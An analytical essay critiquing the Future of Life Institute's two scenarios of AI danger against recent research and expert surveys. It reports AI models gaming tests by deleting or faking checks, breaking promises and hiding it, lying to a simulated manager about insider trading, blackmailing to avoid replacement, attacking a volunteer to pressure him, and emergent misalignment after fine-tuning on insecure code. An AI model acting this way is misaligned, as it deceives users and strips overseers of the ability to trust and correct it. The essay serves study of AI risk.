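| More intelligent beings have better goals | Indifference | Russell sees very little evidence of this, even among people |
| AI did not evolve to compete | Conflict | Hawking replies that survival and resources help with almost any goal |
| Designers can leave out self-preservation | Conflict | Russell replies with the coffee robot, which protects itself for the sake of the coffee |

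Someone can accept all the premises and still object that it is too soon to worry. Russell replies that when to start work depends on how long a solution will take.

Russell's answer about the off switch is weaker than it sounds. A superintelligence would certainly think of the switch, but it would also need a way to protect itself and a reason to do so, and the machine in Russell's own off-switch game has no such reason.

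The indifference premise is the most open to question. People build AI systems and can test their attitude to humans before deploying them, whereas ants neither built the engineer nor can test the engineer's attitude to ants before the dam goes up. A little concern might also be enough where sparing people takes little effort, just as a builder who cared slightly about ants might move the nest. In Scientific American, Russell also points to a commercial incentive, since nobody would buy household robots if one cooked the family cat for dinner. That incentive works best for faults that customers notice early, and less well for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

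### Understanding a request and acting on it

The main objection to FLI's scenario today is that nobody programs an AI's goals the way FLI describes. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text, and then often use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Along the way, the models learn what people usually mean. A modern chatbot asked for the fastest way to the airport will treat a safe arrival as part of the request, although nobody gave it a penalty for danger. Russell expected something like this in 2016, when he wrote that machines could learn human values from the vast written record of what people do and how others react.

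The objection works well against the car example but less well against the scenario as a whole, because understanding an intention is different from acting on it. A swindler has to understand what the victim wants but doesn't act to provide it. Likewise, a model may interpret a request exactly as its user meant it and still do something else because training rewarded that instead.

Training can also go wrong when the designers have chosen the right goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing AI that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both behaviors earned the same score until somebody moved the coin. FLI's examples don't cover this kind of failure. In the airport case, the equivalent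 would be a car that learned the wrong lesson from its practice trips even though the designer had remembered every penalty.

### Specification gaming in recent models

The best evidence on literal obedience comes from tests in which a model can score well by doing something that nobody wants. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight such tests for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). In one, a model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one task is empty, and the automatic check only looks for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another test, the model can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

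Every model gamed in most of the eight settings, Grok 4 most often and the two Claude models least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding tests and 43% in the others, perhaps because developers use so many coding tasks in training.

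Explicitly forbidding the trick reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely did it anyway. In the sales test, the rate fell almost to zero. This partly supports the objection, since some models may have been unsure what the user wanted. But the instruction made much less difference in the coding tests. It also named the exact trick to avoid, which a real user usually can't do, for the same reason that the car's designer forgot about discomfort. Many of these models date from 2025, and the researchers concede that some of their tasks may be ambiguous.

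Ambiguous instructions are a poor explanation for some of the examples in *SysAdmin* (2026). After 15 turns of failing to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the test script. GPT-5 mini couldn't compile a database program, so it read the test and built a fake program that gave the expected answers. It wrote in its reasoning that it would "craft a wrapper that satisfies its checks", so the fake was deliberate and not the result of misunderstanding the request.

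Other failures are harder to interpret. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extracted 509 directions from the instructions given to AI agents and found that seven models satisfied between 79.6% and 86.4% of them. The agents also claimed to have finished 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than they passed the official check. Some of that may be gaming, but an agent that overlooks an instruction or overrates its own work would produce the same numbers.

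### The broken-promise experiment

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested more directly whether a model acts on what its developers want. This is difficult because a model that aims to do what its developers want and one that aims only for a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers could have told the model what the grader preferred, but a capable model might have recognised the test.

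The researchers therefore trained copies of OpenAI's o3 model on thousands of fictional documents. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the two had the opposite preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a copy of o3 from late in its training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model had become much more sensitive to the grader during training. A second test, about falsifying reports, had a similar result. In one transcript, the late copy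 recalled that the leaders considered any broken commitment a failure. It then made the promise, broke it and didn't tell the user.

This is strong evidence that understanding isn't enough, though the researchers picked the transcript because it was striking. The case also differs from FLI's picture of an obedient machine that takes people too literally, because the model did something it believed its developers didn't want.

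The experiment can't establish how often released models behave this way, because the versions of o3 had no safety training and the researchers had planted the conflict. In simpler tests of coding style, the shift towards the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. There is some evidence from a released model, however. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

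### Side effects and self-preservation

There is less evidence for the geoengineering half of the scenario. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken actions nobody intended, with minimal impact on the real world. FLI's example is still an extrapolation, because no system yet has the power over the physical world that it imagines.

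The Jerusalem Post reports that in simulated tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often acted to preserve itself when it faced replacement. Omohundro's argument predicts this, but the model may have been imitating a familiar character rather than working out that it needed to survive to finish its task. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive.

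Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from its newer models. If imitation was the whole cause, better training data might fix the problem permanently. If Omohundro is right, the incentive could return in more capable systems with long projects to finish, regardless of the stories in their training data.

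## Which dangers the two scenarios leave out

FLI presents its two scenarios as the most likely ones and doesn't claim that they are the only ones. But *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes no others under the heading "How can AI be dangerous?", so what they leave out matters. We can sort the possibilities by whether people intended harm and whether the AI pursued the goal they gave it.

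| | The AI pursues the goal people gave it | The AI does something else |
|---|---|---|
| People intend harm | First scenario: a drone hunts the people its owner chose | A weapon mistakes its owner's troops for the enemy |
| People intend no harm | Second scenario: the car races to the airport | Training produces a different goal, or the system breaks down |

FLI's examples fill the left-hand column. Several other dangers belong on the right, or don't fit the grid at all.

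### Cases that fit badly

The game-playing AI that learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin belongs at the bottom right. FLI's wording can be read broadly enough to include it, because FLI blames the second scenario on imperfect alignment. But in both of FLI's examples, the machine carries out the task people set it. This difference affects the remedy. The car's designer can change the goal to account for danger and discomfort, whereas the game's designers already had the right goal and needed more varied training levels.

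When someone misuses a general tool, it is unclear whose intentions count. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), a page written for FLI, describes researchers who took AI built for discovering drugs and reversed its reward so that it sought toxicity. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, many of them predicted to be deadlier than any existing chemical weapon. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a hacker flips one sign in the program of a system meant to cure cancer, and it tries to cause as much cancer as possible. Because the hacker intends harm and the original builders did not, the hacker belongs in the top row and the builders in the bottom one. A reader who looks for the first scenario only in systems built as weapons would overlook both examples.

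The two scenarios leave out plain malfunction, which can be dangerous without a bad goal or a bad person. FLI mentions it earlier on the same page, where it contrasts a laptop crash with a failure in a pacemaker or a power grid. Malfunction also fits poorly with FLI's moral that the concern is competence, since a pacemaker that stops working is dangerous because it is incompetent.

Structural risk is the hardest danger to place in either scenario. The harm comes from interactions among many actors and systems, without a single culprit or faulty machine. Eisenpress's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market, although nobody on Wall Street wanted that. Prices largely recovered the same day.

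Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a slower story that ends much worse:

1. Companies let language models handle their correspondence, and people buy robots to help at work and at home.
2. Some countries grant robots legal rights. Robots take over most jobs, and then become most of the economy's customers and voters.
3. Solar panels for machines earn more than crops, so landowners cover their farmland with them.
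4. People protest, but they no longer have the money or votes to change anything, and most of them starve.

This story would go beside the car, at the bottom left of the grid, because nobody intended harm and the machines did useful work. Yet no single machine has to find a destructive method for its goal. A robot that installs solar panels exactly as its owner wishes is aligned with that owner, and fixing it would not save the farms. The danger comes from the combined effect of all the systems, which a grid covering one AI and the people who direct it leaves out.

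The story relies on several political choices that voters could reject, above all giving robots the vote. But people could lose control gradually without that step. They could keep every formal right and still depend so heavily on automated systems that they couldn't replace or overrule them.

Reducing the danger in one of FLI's scenarios can also increase the danger in the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma about AGI. A misaligned AGI might take power from people, but an AGI that reliably obeys would give its controllers more power than anyone can be trusted with. FLI writes about aligning AI's goals with "ours" but doesn't say whose goals those are. If they were a dictator's, perfect alignment would remove the danger in the second scenario and make the first much worse.

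### Is there no reason to expect malevolence?

FLI writes that there is "no reason to expect AI to become intentionally benevolent or malevolent". The best-known challenge to this is an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues first published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (gave the finished model a little extra training) on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

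The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to a Nature press release from January 2026. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. In one answer, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

Their co-author Owain Evans described the controls in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the researchers removed the flaws from the code, the misalignment went away. It also mostly went away when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for example for a class on computer security. The misalignment therefore apparently depended on the model deceiving a user who trusted it. Evans suggests that a generally bad assistant is easier to learn than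 the odd character who is honest about everything except Python code, but says nobody has a full explanation. The people the team asked to predict the result did not expect it.

The 20% figure overstates how often the model misbehaved. It comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

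Emergent misalignment has triggers other than insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank. The team also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Inside GPT-4o they found a pattern of activity they associate with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

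Researchers chose the bad training data in all these experiments, so the results might show only that a saboteur can corrupt a model. Evans described two cases closer to ordinary development. In one, Anthropic trained a Claude model in coding environments where it could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed unrelated bad behaviour, including attempts to sabotage safety research. In the other, Anthropic found some misalignment in models it had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had wanted those models to be obedient, not hostile, and used them only internally.

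Later work suggests the effect is less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 openly available models they tested showed it in both training runs, and both were very large. One of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust. After training on secure code it wrote "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them. The misalignment appeared late in training, usually after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven training runs with the effect, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

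*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to surface features of the data. A few good examples initially seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of the improvement depended on the length of the answers.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They compared the original model's internal activity on test questions with its activity on the training data. The closer the two were for a question, the more evil the model's answer was after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Models that were only told to play an evil character showed no such pattern.

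Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, add support for the character explanation. They traced the harmful patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Yet fine-tuning models on those pages did not reliably make them misaligned, while fine-tuning them on questions and answers based on the same content did. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, think the dispute remains open partly because each side has used different models and data. They also found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, so "evil" may be too simple a word for what the training produces.

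How much of this counts against FLI depends on what "malevolent" means. If malevolence requires hatred, the experiments don't show it, because a model can write a cruel sentence without feeling anything. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some of the affected models even describe themselves as aligned while producing harmful answers.

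But FLI's test for goals is less strict, since it judges its heat-seeking missile by behaviour alone. By that standard, a model that recommends enslaving people when asked for its philosophical thoughts is behaving malevolently. We then have some reason to expect malevolence, because developers train models on human writing, which is full of malevolent characters, and further training can accidentally make a model act like one of them.

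FLI's claim about emotion needs a similar qualification, because something that works like an emotion can change what Claude does even if Claude feels nothing. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports an experiment on patterns inside Claude that correspond to emotions. Strengthening the pattern for desperation raised the rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 72%, and strengthening the one for calm reduced it to zero.

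This evidence doesn't show what a superintelligence would want, which is what FLI was writing about. Most of it consists of answers that models gave to test questions after researchers had deliberately trained them badly. A superintelligence might come from very different training, and its developers would have more reason to check for hostility now that they know about the effect.

Hostile behaviour can also be a means to a goal. Anthropic (2026) recounts that an autonomous AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and after a volunteer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him. Anthropic interprets the attack as an attempt to force him to change his mind. If so, it is an example of the second scenario, even though it looks like spite.

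The builder in FLI's anthill example is indifferent to the ants and might spare them if moving the dam took no extra effort, but a builder who wanted to kill ants would flood them anyway. If AI can become hostile by accident, making it easy for a powerful system to leave people alone is not enough to protect them.

### Do experts think these two scenarios most likely?

The only polls FLI cites on its main page, including one at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, are about when human-level AI will arrive. They don't cover how AI might cause harm.

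Other surveys also asked about the total risk from AI, so their results don't show which dangers the experts had in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012–2014 in which technical AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 7%, and people in more speculative fields put it at around 20%. In a large later survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction at 5–10%, depending on the question. FLI's current overview says that more than half of AI experts see a one in ten chance of extinction, which matches only the top of that range.

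For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, including some at FLI, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. They sent the survey in August 2020, and 75 people replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused such a catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other".

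Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control, as in FLI's geoengineering example. The median respondent gave those three a combined 50%, which is considerable support for the second scenario but leaves half the probability for other possibilities. The respondents also disagreed sharply. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. On average, they weren't confident in their answers. Because the group was so small and specialised, the survey is better evidence of disagreement than of what AI researchers in general believed.

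A newer and broader survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with 272 experts. They chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. These came top:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
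| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%, and even the top risk received only about twice that. The result fits FLI's first scenario fairly well. Misalignment is not among the five, although it might have done better over a longer period, since FLI's worst example requires a superintelligence. Neither scenario describes power centralisation, which came second.

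Some commentators reject one of FLI's two scenarios. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found eight speakers who think the danger comes from human misuse, not autonomous AI. FLI's claim that experts think these two scenarios are the most likely was unsupported when FLI published the page, and later surveys don't establish it.

### Other ways of dividing the danger

Yampolskiy's taxonomy, partly funded by FLI, appeared in the same year as FLI's page. It sorts dangerous AI by cause (on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, or independently) and by whether the problem arises before or after deployment. Timing is a useful addition because a safe system can become dangerous later if someone hacks it, and testing before release would not catch that. Environmental causes, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a computer's memory, are more exotic.

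Yampolskiy considers deliberately malevolent design the most dangerous kind, since a malicious designer can include every other flaw on purpose. It is not necessarily the most common kind. Still, at least one expert in FLI's circle put more weight on human malevolence than FLI appears to in its moral about competence.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which Eisenpress recommends, lists four sources of danger: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. Organisational risks are the furthest from FLI's two scenarios. A laboratory with a weak safety culture could release a dangerous system by accident even if its staff meant well and knew how to build a safe one.

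Critch and Tsimerman consider only events that kill all or nearly all people, and classify them by who intended the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. These five categories cover every such event, which FLI's two scenarios don't, but they leave out everything less deadly, including permanent loss of control.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish harm that AI drives itself, harm that it enables people to do, and harm that arises from people, institutions and machines together. They accept that these overlap. Their main contribution is to separate extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people might be numerous and prosperous but unable to influence their future. They insist that each step towards such an outcome needs its own evidence. By that standard,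 FLI would have to explain why the wrecked ecosystem in its geoengineering example leads to permanent ruin, and why nobody could repair the damage.

The same four cases come out differently under each scheme:

| Case | Yampolskiy | Hendrycks and colleagues | Critch and Tsimerman, if nearly everyone dies | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists launch killer drones | On purpose | Malicious use | Individuals | AI-enabled |
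| Two countries' weapons start an unplanned war | On purpose | AI race | States | Sociotechnical |
| A geoengineering system wrecks the ecosystem | By mistake | Rogue AI | Nobody, or the AI if it kills people to stop them interfering | AI-driven |
| A machine economy crowds people out | Independently | AI race | Nobody | Sociotechnical |

FLI calls the AI war inadvertent, but Critch and Tsimerman would class it as intentional, because they count any catastrophe that results from an intention to kill some people as intentional. The machine economy is easier to place in these schemes than in FLI's, though Yampolskiy allows for it only by remarking that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each one is safe.

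Adding more categories doesn't stop them from overlapping. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides the danger into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and describes most real cases as likely to combine them. For instance, competition might lead a company to release a misaligned model early, and a criminal might then exploit it.

### FLI's later lists

FLI has since filled some of the gaps. Eisenpress's 2024 page has three headings: bad actors, systemic risks and rogue AI. The section on bad actors discusses biological weapons and cyberattacks, and so covers the general tools that the old page leaves out. The systemic risks include AI in the command of nuclear weapons and a gradual loss of human control over the economy and politics. Eisenpress also drops the old page's claim about likelihood, and says the examples are not a complete list or necessarily the most likely dangers.

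The example of rogue AI also differs from FLI's example of a car that misbehaves because nobody mentioned the passenger's comfort. In a simulation, researchers had GPT-4 trade shares and explicitly warned it that using a certain tip would be illegal. Under pressure to make a profit, it used the tip anyway, then lied about it to its simulated manager.

In its current overview, the Future of Life Institute returns to the two older scenarios and adds a third, in which an AI uses drastic methods to maximise a company's profits. But it advises readers not to focus on any single way AI might do harm, because it thinks the danger comes from superior intelligence. It compares such an AI to a chess program, which doesn't rely on one particular move to beat a human.

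That is good advice about a superintelligence, whose methods people may be unable to predict, but it applies less well to structural risk. The trading algorithms of 2010 were fast and numerous but not very intelligent, and people could lose jobs or some political influence to systems that are cheaper than they are but no more intelligent.
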